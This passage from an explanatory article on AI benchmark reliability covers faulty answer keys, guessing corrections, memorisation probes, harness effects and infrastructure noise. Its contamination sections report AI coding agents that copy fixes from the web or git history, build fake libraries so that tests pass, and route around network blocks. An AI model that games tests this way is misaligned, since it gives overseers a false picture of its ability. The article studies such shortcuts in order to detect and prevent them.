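| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

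After the repairs, all seven models did better on the changed questions than on the rest of the test. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52% on the changed questions and about 40% on the rest. Selecting questions that models failed would produce this gap, because an easy question could get into HLE only if its key was wrong.

Another possible explanation is that the reviewers sometimes moved a key towards what models tend to say, since they could see the models' answers while revising the keys. Expert adjudicators made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

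One repaired question shows how hard it can be to decide which answer is correct. In speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, a small model drafts the next words and a large one accepts or rejects them. The chance of accepting a word is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model is used for both steps. The original key gave less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The corrected key gives exactly 1, because the two probabilities are identical in theory. An engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware could defend the first answer. Stating in the question that the calculation is exact would remove the ambiguity better than changing the key.

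Correcting the answer keys hardly changed the order of the models. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first before and after, and the corrections only broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. The wrong keys therefore affected comparisons between the models less than estimates of how much the models knew.

The models' stated confidence offers an easy way to find such errors. HLE's grading software compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (lower is better) fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. The model had seemed overconfident partly because the old key marked some of its confident, correct answers wrong. A builder can look for questions on which several models confidently give the same answer but the key marks it wrong, then have an expert solve them without seeing the key's answer or the models'.

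### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to get the key right. But in May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version in June:

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
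| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI had previously thought that far fewer problems contained errors. When it published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. It reasoned that if models could solve at most 70% of the problems and another 10% were faulty, the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. With errors in 42% of the problems, that conclusion no longer follows, because faulty problems could account for the entire 30% that seemed out of reach.

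Sometimes the error was in the problem, not the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mistake in the wording of a public sample problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, with the answer 281718171540, but the key gave the answer to the problem the author had meant to write. A person who knew what the author intended might have missed the mistake.

According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, much as in HLE. The old scores were therefore somewhat useful for choosing between models, but less reliable as evidence that a certain kind of mathematics was beyond AI.

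### Ceilings and lucky guesses

If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores about $1-e$. Using the 15.4% figure for HLE, that score would be about 85%. It would be about 74% if every question that Zhai and colleagues changed had been impossible to pass.

Models can exceed this ceiling, as they can with the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They scored between 8% and 20% on the repaired questions even before the repairs. Some repairs only clarified a question whose answer key was already right, and where the key was wrong, a model that makes the same mistake as the question's author is marked correct.

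Guessing has the opposite effect and raises scores. With four options, a model that knows nothing will still get about 25%. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest. Then

$$\text{observed} = k + \frac{1-k}{m} \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\text{observed} - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

For an observed score of 85% with four options, this gives $k = (0.85 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80$. In a test of 100 questions, the model knew 80 answers and guessed the other 20, getting five right.

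The correction is based on blind guessing, so it can overstate what a model knows. A model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing right, so on a 100-question test it could score 85% by knowing only 70 answers and guessing 15 of the other 30 correctly. The correction never changes the order of models on the same test, but it widens the gaps between them. Scores of 85% and 70%, for example, become 80% and 60%. The correction matters most in comparisons between multiple-choice and short-answer scores. FrontierMath scores need hardly any correction, because an answer might have twelve digits.

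Scoring can also reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE's main score gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses can beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. An old remedy from school examinations is to deduct a third of a point for each wrong answer to a four-option question, so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. Another approach is to score accuracy and the rate of invented answers separately, as Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, does in its knowledge test AA-Omniscience, according to its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

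### Recall, calculation or reasoning

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model remembered it or worked it out. A pharmacist may remember that thiazides raise lithium levels, while a student could work it out from how the kidneys handle salt. The question about hummingbird tendons is harder to answer by reasoning, because few people could derive the number without having read about the anatomy.

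HLE's organisers launched its newest version, HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, in September 2026. Artificial Analysis describes 500 of them as reasoning questions and 500 as knowledge questions. Reporting the halves separately would be more informative than reporting the total, because a model that scores 90% on one half and 50% on the other gets the same 70% as a model that scores 70% on both, but would suit very different work. The division can't be exact, however, since a question that requires reasoning when its author writes it requires only recall from a model trained on the solution.

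FrontierMath mixes several skills too. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes its problems as requiring deep background knowledge and precise calculation to reach a short answer. FrontierMath gives no credit for a proof, so a model can pass by extrapolating a pattern from small cases, which a mathematician would still need to prove.

Epoch gives models Python, which lets them search through millions of cases or check a formula numerically, so some problems become partly tests of programming. Without it, slips in long arithmetic would hide some of a model's mathematical ability. The model must also manage a budget of a million tokens (fragments of text) and has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

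Web search mostly affects recall. A model that can look up hummingbird anatomy has to find and understand the right paper instead of remembering the answer, which is a different skill and closer to what a biologist would do. GPQA's question writers aimed for questions that a search wouldn't settle. The outsiders' 34% suggests that they largely succeeded with human test-takers, but a model may also find the benchmark's answers online. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools. Tables should list scores with and without search in separate columns.

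### Problems that nobody has solved

All these tests use closed questions, meaning that the author knows the answer and has made sure there is only one. Researchers also have to find questions worth asking, and they cannot know in advance whether those questions have answers. A high score on closed questions is therefore incomplete evidence of research ability.

Epoch AI has built a separate test from open research problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), a program checks each proposed solution, and a solution counts towards the main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Models get Python, a command line and web search, and make four attempts at each problem. Web search is much less of a threat to the test's validity because there is no published solution to find. There is also no answer key that could contain errors, but the checking program can have faults, which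 is one reason a mathematician reviews the solutions.

This only works for problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find, such as constructing an object with certain properties. A new theory or a long conceptual proof would need a different kind of check. The results are coarse, since two models of quite different ability may both solve none of the problems. A problem is also of little use once its solution is public.

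Other evidence suggests that models have become useful in research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Changes in how often mathematicians disclose AI use may explain some of the rise. But the 6% are preprints about work that mathematicians chose to write up, and no set of closed questions can represent that work.

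### Where current models stand

Leading models passed 90% on GPQA Diamond in late 2025. At 92%, a model misses 16 of the 198 questions, so a few wrong or ambiguous answer keys can decide the ranking of the top models. Artificial Analysis now lists both GPQA Diamond and the original HLE among its legacy tests. GPQA Diamond can still show that a small or cheap model is weak, but it no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

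On HLE-Diamond, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 71.3% and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9%. With 1,000 questions, Fable's eight-point lead is too large to be luck, but the 0.9-point gap between Astra and Neon could easily be. As scores rise, any wrong answer keys that the organisers missed will make up a growing share of the questions that the best model fails. If 5% of the keys were wrong, they would already account for about a quarter of Fable's failures.

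Epoch AI ranks GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first on FrontierMath. The benchmark's Tier 4 is too small for fine comparisons. Two of its 43 problems are public and the score excludes them, so each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 percentage points, and a five-point lead amounts to two problems.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

A test of difficult questions can't show whether a model is dependable on simple ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions of a task.

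The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the measure required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the versions in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

Random mistakes explain part of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time on one try would be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to somebody who wants to automate a job with many steps, where one mistake can spoil the result. It also separates the best five models by 12 points, compared with two points for single tries.

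Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, perhaps because more reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misread in the picture. A buyer who works only with text should therefore look at the text results separately, since the overall score may understate how dependable a model would be for that work.

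Kelly and colleagues also selected questions by model failure. At least one of five models had to fail the prompt at the head of each family at least once in four tries. The test therefore contains known weak spots, so its error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Wrong answer keys are less of a worry than in HLE, because anyone who looks at the picture can recount the mugs. Still, one wrong key could make every model lose credit for a whole family, or 0.7 points, on the stricter measure.

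## Keeping answers out of the model's reach

Good tests and a correct answer key are of little use if the model can get hold of the answers. This is called *contamination*: the model met the tasks or their solutions in training, or it finds them during the test. In the Astropy task, for example, a model could obtain the programmer's two-line repair without working it out in several ways:

- *From training.* The repair is public, so the model may have learned it along with the rest of Astropy's code.
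- *By searching.* During the test, the agent may look up the pull request on GitHub or download a newer version of Astropy.
- *From the test environment.* The organisers may have left the repair, the hidden tests or the expected results where the agent can read them.

Fixing one of these leaks may do nothing about the others. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model memorized in training, and as NIST points out, an agent can look up the solution to a task even if the task is too new to have been in its training data.

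### What models remember

In February 2026, OpenAI published a test of how much of SWE-bench Verified models have memorized. OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated each reply, from "none" to "strong", by how much it revealed about the task that was not already in the conversation. For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

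All three models recalled details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence about a login function in Django, a framework for building websites. The function should not query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and gave the exact condition that the programmer had added, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for an Astropy task and quoted a code comment word for word.
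- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It reproduced the description of a Django fault in checking usernames, and the repair with its line numbers.

These examples aren't equally strong evidence. The hint to GPT-5.2 revealed half of the condition, so only the part about the password counts. Opus quoted code that the repair deleted, which it could have learned from an older copy of Astropy without seeing the repair. Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence, because a model can't interpret a bare ID unless it has seen the pull request or the benchmark.

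Memory helps most when a task has unstated requirements. For example, one Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, but its description doesn't explicitly ask for that name. GPT-5.2 seemed to have memorized the name from Django's release notes, and its output mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. A good programmer can usually complete a fairly described task without remembering anything, but skill alone isn't enough to work out an arbitrary name, so memory can decide the result on the `edit_only` task.

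The same reasoning shows why such a probe can't tell us how inflated a score is. Let $r$ be the share of tasks on which a model remembers enough to pass, and $s$ the share of those tasks that it would have solved anyway. Then

$$\text{inflation} = r\,(1 - s)$$

If a model remembers 20% of the tasks but would have solved 90% of those without remembering them, its score is 2 points too high. If it would have solved 10% of them, its score is 18 points too high. OpenAI's examples prove that $r$, the share of tasks a model remembers, is above zero, but OpenAI did not publish that share for each model. The probe doesn't measure $s$, the share of remembered tasks the model would have solved anyway.

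Even a full count would be hard to interpret. A model that produces a patch after 15 turns with an examiner who has the answer might not produce it during ordinary work, and a model that can't quote the patch might still have memorized which file to open.

OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch. But two months later, its announcement of GPT-5.5 included a note about evidence of memorisation on the benchmark, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 included a similar footnote about several SWE-bench versions.

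### Testing models on disguised code

A more direct way to estimate the effect of memory is to make the tasks unfamiliar and measure how far scores fall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translated the new names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the bug and the tests stayed the same.

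| Model | Original | Description reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | 42.3% |

Three of the four models lost between 6 and 11 points. Gemini lost 14.4 points, but this figure is not comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

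Rewording the descriptions made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on the familiar text of the bug reports. The new names caused most of the drop in performance. Agents took 62% to 116% more steps on the disguised code, and in the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed, over 80% of the extra steps were spent navigating the project. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

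There are at least two possible explanations for the lower scores. The models may have lost the benefit of having seen these projects before, or the new names may have made the code harder to read. Changing `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, for example, removes a clue about what the class contains.

To separate the two, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder in itself. But the disguise reduced this model's successes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, and a drop of that size here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The researchers ran this test on no other model.

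Familiarity with a project is also different from remembering an answer. A programmer who knows Django well will find a bug in it faster, which helps a team that uses Django. A team with private code doesn't get this benefit and should expect results closer to the disguised scores. The 6 to 11 points are therefore better read as a rough measure of how much familiarity with famous projects helps than as the share of answers that models have memorised.

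In an initial probe, Chen and colleagues also had people reveal each description bit by bit and check what the models added. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks. That figure includes cases where a model named only the affected file or function, which someone who knows the project could often guess. On more than 18% of tasks, the models reproduced concrete parts of the patch or the tests, which is much stronger evidence of recall.

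### Answers found by searching

NIST searched the logs of its own agent tests for cases in which a model had looked up the answer, and published the results in December 2025. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 had used a flag or walkthrough from the web to solve a task in three cases, and o3 in one. Competitors often post such walkthroughs after a contest. Cybench answers are short strings, like those on a question benchmark, and an agent could copy a published answer to an expert question just as easily. On SWE-bench Verified, NIST found that o3 had read a newer version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks. None of the other models it checked had succeeded that way.

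Newer models search far more. Cursor, which sells a coding editor and its own model, Composer 2.5, had an auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the project's version history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

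Opus 4.8 used a retrieved fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. But when Cursor closed off the web and the version history, the model's score fell only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could have solved most of those tasks without one.

Dan and colleagues found much the same when they revised SWE-bench Pro. A leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it still passed 237 of them. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. In both experiments, only about a quarter to a third of the passes that involved copying depended on it.

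The effect varies too much between models to correct for by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In Cursor's experiment, Composer 2.5's score fell by 20.7 points, and the older Claude Opus 4.6's by less than one. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but the result is more credible because its own model did worst.

Some benchmarks allow internet access but penalize its misuse. FrontierCode 1.1 gives a zero to runs that looked up solutions, but according to Epoch AI, it still allows legitimate use of the web. Terminal-Bench introduced a similar rule for version 2.0. Submitters must supply the logs of all passing attempts for an AI judge to read, and they can challenge its verdict.

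Giving zero to every run that retrieves the solution discourages copying, but it can badly understate a model's ability. If Cursor had applied this rule, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32%, compared with the 73% it achieved when it could not retrieve the solution. Rerunning the flagged tasks without access to the solution would give a better estimate.

It can also be hard to say what counts as unfair. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin at Poolside, which develops coding models, describes a Terminal-Bench task about reproducing an image by tracing rays of light. The agent found a well-known small program for a similar problem on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Engineers routinely do the same. Adams and colleagues suggest telling the agent in the prompt which sources are off limits. In early tests this reduced cheating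 but did not end it, though it does make it fairer to penalize an agent that uses those sources anyway.

### Answers left in the test environment

A project on GitHub comes with its *version history*, a record of every change made to it. The builders of a coding benchmark set the project's files back to their state before the repair. But if they copied the project after the repair, the history still contains the repair, and the agent can read it without internet access. The SWE-bench Pro environments had this flaw.

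Several groups have counted how often models took advantage of it, but they counted different things:

| Model | Rate | Out of | What counted | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | over 12% each | reviewed runs | Copying the repair from the history | Datacurve |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 731 runs | Taking the repair from the history | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 tasks passed | Any deliberate shortcut | Luo and colleagues |
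| Fable 5 | 73% | 49 tasks passed | Any deliberate shortcut | Luo and colleagues |
| Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 tasks passed | Any deliberate shortcut | Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 tasks passed | Any deliberate shortcut | Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 tasks passed | Any deliberate shortcut | Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 tasks passed | Any deliberate shortcut | Luo and colleagues |

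VentureBeat reports Datacurve's figure of over 12%. If it belongs to the same audit as Datacurve's error rates for verifiers, there were about 90 runs per model, so 12% is only about eleven runs. In his talk, Shi gives higher rates for Opus 4.6 (25%) and Opus 4.7 (18%), but about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. He doesn't say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of successful runs, they would fit VentureBeat's figure, since 12% of all runs is about 25% of the successes for a model that passes about half the time.

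GPT models do this too, although Shi's figures could suggest otherwise. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately took a shortcut in at least one successful attempt on 71 of 104 tasks. They had language models judge the logs of successful runs. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34.

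The fall to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. Most of it came from agents using version history less. But Luo and colleagues worked with existing logs, from test set-ups that differed in whether the agent could reach the history or the internet. Astra may have been less inclined to look up answers, or its set-up may have given it less access to them.

The leak can also affect training. Poolside noticed that one of its models had improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend of training, to about 64%, without a similar gain on other tests. The model was finding the solutions in the history. According to Shi, Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. He doesn't say why, so the change may be unrelated to the leak.

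Leaks of this kind also occur outside coding. NIST discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left within their reach. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Luo et al., 2026) reports the most extreme case, in which an auditing system called BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
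|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Learning the answers in training, finding them online | Later leaks of the tasks | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Fresh tasks | Learning the answers in training, for current models | Searching, if the solution is public | Constant new work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
| Removing later history | Reading the repair in the project's records | Other copies in the environment | Very little |
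| No network | Searching | Memory, and files left in the environment | No test of ordinary web use |
| Grading in a separate environment | Tampering with the grader or with files outside the submission | Copied answers, and fakes inside the submission | More computing, and occasional mismatches between environments |
| Reviewing transcripts | Nothing by itself, but it exposes known shortcuts | Memory, and shortcuts nobody has thought of | Reviewers' time and false alarms |

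Removing the later history is the easiest of these measures, and there seems little reason not to do it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs remove only the changes made after the bug report, while CAIS and Cursor replace the whole history with a single entry. Epoch AI's method seems better, because engineers often consult older changes to find out why somebody wrote a line of code. After Superconductor, a vendor, removed only the later history, it found no trace of the later repairs in its agents' logs, although two agents tried to download the missing part.

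Blocking the network is more of a compromise. CAIS blocked only GitHub's addresses and warns that stronger models may find a way around its fixes. At Poolside, agents that couldn't reach GitHub looked for the solution in web archives and collections of published software packages. The block also interfered with installing software the tests needed. Cursor therefore allows access only to a list of package collections, and Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model itself. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 had downloaded the task's own project in 25 of 642 runs.

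Some tasks need the internet, such as a Terminal-Bench task that has the agent download a video. Others become much harder without it. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent has to write a description of a robot arm, and three models had copied a published one. After Luo and colleagues cut off the network, each model got three new attempts, and only Fable 5 succeeded, in one of its three.

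Dan and colleagues also grade each submission in a fresh copy of the environment. Some agents that could not download a missing software library had made a fake one outside their submission, so their runs passed in their own environment but failed in the fresh copy. A fake inside the submission would still pass, so Dan and colleagues check for that separately. In *Multi-step SWE*, the verifier rebuilds the agent's program from source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected results. For tasks that rely on public test collections, the builders also changed some values, such as account balances in tests for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that memorised outputs no longer match.

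Benchmark builders can easily think they have closed a leak when they haven't. On one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the fix from the repository's history and confirmed that the agent's original command no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Besides retrying the original command, builders therefore have to run agents on the revised task and read what they did.

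Transcript review is the only remedy in the table that can reveal a leak nobody expected, but NIST warns that spot checks can miss rare cases. For o3, there were 2 cases in 498 runs, so someone who read 50 transcripts at random would have an 81% chance of missing both. An AI reviewer can read every transcript, though Adams and colleagues note that their judges catch only known kinds of cheating. People therefore still need to read some transcripts without a fixed list of things to look for.

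### Private tests and who can check them

Private tasks protect against models learning the answers in training or finding them online, so agents can keep their normal web access during the test. Cursor prefers its internal benchmark, CursorBench, partly for this reason. The tasks come from its own engineers' sessions with the product, and Jain argues in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that they also match developers' real experience better than public benchmarks do.

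Ganhotra objects that outsiders cannot check the results of a company's private tests. His example is OpenAI's internal benchmark Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and did not explain what the tasks were or how it had vetted them. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those from private tests, to come with an audit trail that covers flaws found in the tasks, unstated requirements, measures against leaks and a separate score for any cleaner subset.

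The history of SWE-bench Pro supports him. OpenAI could audit the public tasks because Scale AI had released them, and it withdrew its recommendation because of what it found. A private benchmark with just as many faulty tasks could stay in use for years. A company that owns a private test can also tune its model to the test, deliberately or not. But publication has a drawback too. Datacurve published DeepSWE's newly written tasks with their reference solutions, so later models may learn them.

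Fresh tasks avoid some of this conflict, because builders can publish each set and move on to the next. Automatic collection, as in SWE-rebench, takes little labor but brings in the usual mismatches between descriptions and tests. Building tasks carefully by hand takes much more. At the 40 hours per task that Lu and colleagues report for FrontierCode, replacing 100 tasks a year would occupy about two people full time.

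A company choosing a model for its own use is better off with a private test, since it can inspect the tasks itself. A private score in a developer's announcement is much weaker evidence. It would be more convincing if an independent organisation held the tasks, ran competing models on them and published a sample along with the error rates of its verifiers. The organisation could also release each set of tasks after retiring it, so outsiders could check the old scores without the current answers being revealed.

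## Running the test: harness, budget, repeats and error bars

A team running a finished benchmark still has to choose the harness, reasoning effort, budget, machine and number of attempts, each of which can change the result.

### How much the harness matters

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, compared the effect of the harness with that of the model. Twelve models run in the same harness passed between 4.3% and 21.1% of the tasks, a spread of 16.8 points. Changing the harness produced a smaller spread, 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 in five harnesses and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in three. They conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness.

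That ratio depends on the models and harnesses compared. A range tends to grow as more items are included, and some of the twelve models are weak. For two models on a buyer's shortlist, the harness can matter as much as the choice of model. In the shared harness, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 6.0 points, less than the 7.2-point gap between Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst harnesses.

Most of these figures also come from single runs, so chance may explain part of the spread. Liu and Han (2026) measured how large that part could be in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same setup typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did switching harnesses. Switching models changed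 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no harness had a clear lead.

Scores did differ for particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of 445 tasks, probably in part because it does not continue a response that hits the length limit. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. A harness's result with one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

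Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, report a much larger effect from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the best and worst harnesses for the same model are 19.4 points apart. Part of the difference probably comes from older, weaker models. The elaborate harness OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by less with stronger models. But on larger jobs, such as writing a whole program, Hu and colleagues found that only the stronger models could make good use of a complex harness. A harness can also score low because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

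### A uniform harness or each developer's best

An evaluator can run every model in the same harness or run each one in the harness its developer prefers, and this choice can reverse a ranking. CAIS ran models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness with only a command line, and compared the results with the developers' own figures. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5% in Terminus-2 but trailed it by 53.4% to 57.7% in the developers' figures. The harness may not explain the whole reversal, since CAIS blocked access to leaked solutions and the developers may not have.

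Running every model in the same harness shows which does better with the same basic tools, which is useful for tracking progress over time. Buyers usually want to know which product gets more work done, so tests in the developers' own harnesses are more useful to them. A shared harness may favor a model trained in a similar one. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points in another. Epoch AI points out that evaluators need commercial products to assess the frontier, but that these products make results harder to reproduce. Its SWE-bench Verified page therefore lists results from a simple harness alongside some from Claude Code and Codex.

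### Reasoning effort and budget

Higher reasoning effort often helps, but not reliably. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. It solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. With one attempt per task, that difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the extra effort hurt. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that the model solved at every level, the highest effort cost about 4.5 times as much as the lowest.

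Effort can also change what a benchmark measures. In SWE-bench Pro's original environment, which included later version history, GPT-5.6 Sol read the human-written fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its score at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Without that check, a reader might have credited the whole gain from higher effort to better reasoning.

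The best effort setting also varies by model. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train other models, medium effort gave the best average for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. For the later GPT-5.3 Codex, high effort did better and used 2.8 times as many tokens.

A harness can also increase the time or money each task takes. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, found that Codex raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score at low effort from 61.8% to 75.6% but nearly doubled the average time per task, from 74 to 145 seconds. Codex might have lost some of that advantage under a tight time limit. Higher spending doesn't always improve the score. In Liu and Han's runs of GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the pass rate.

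### Memory, time limits and slow servers

An agent installs software and runs programs, so the machine also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Only the computing resources changed, in six steps from the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit. The score rose by 6 points in total.

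At the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its resource allocation, even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these errors to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. With even more resources, the score rose faster than the errors fell because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

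In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing large data-science packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any code. Others program the mathematics directly and need little memory. Raising the memory limit therefore shifts the advantage from these agents to those that use heavy tools. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

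A time limit affects some agents more than others. Sun, Han and colleagues stopped each attempt at *Agents' Last Exam* after five hours. Only 3.8% of attempts reached the limit, but the share ranged from 0.3% in one harness to 5.7% in another. The interrupted attempts scored 20.7 on average, and the rest scored 33.2. If the interrupted attempts would have scored as well as the rest with more time, the limit lowered the overall average by only about half a point.

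The effect can be larger when time is short. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair a faulty computer system. For the two GPT-6 models, between a quarter and a third of failures were attempts in which the agent never declared the job finished. For most other models, the share was under a tenth. It was even higher for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 than for the GPT-6 models, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to its provider's service. A slow server can therefore lower a model's score, which is fair when testing a product but misleading when testing what the model can do.

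### The same agent gives different results

Two runs rarely give the same score, even with every setting fixed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

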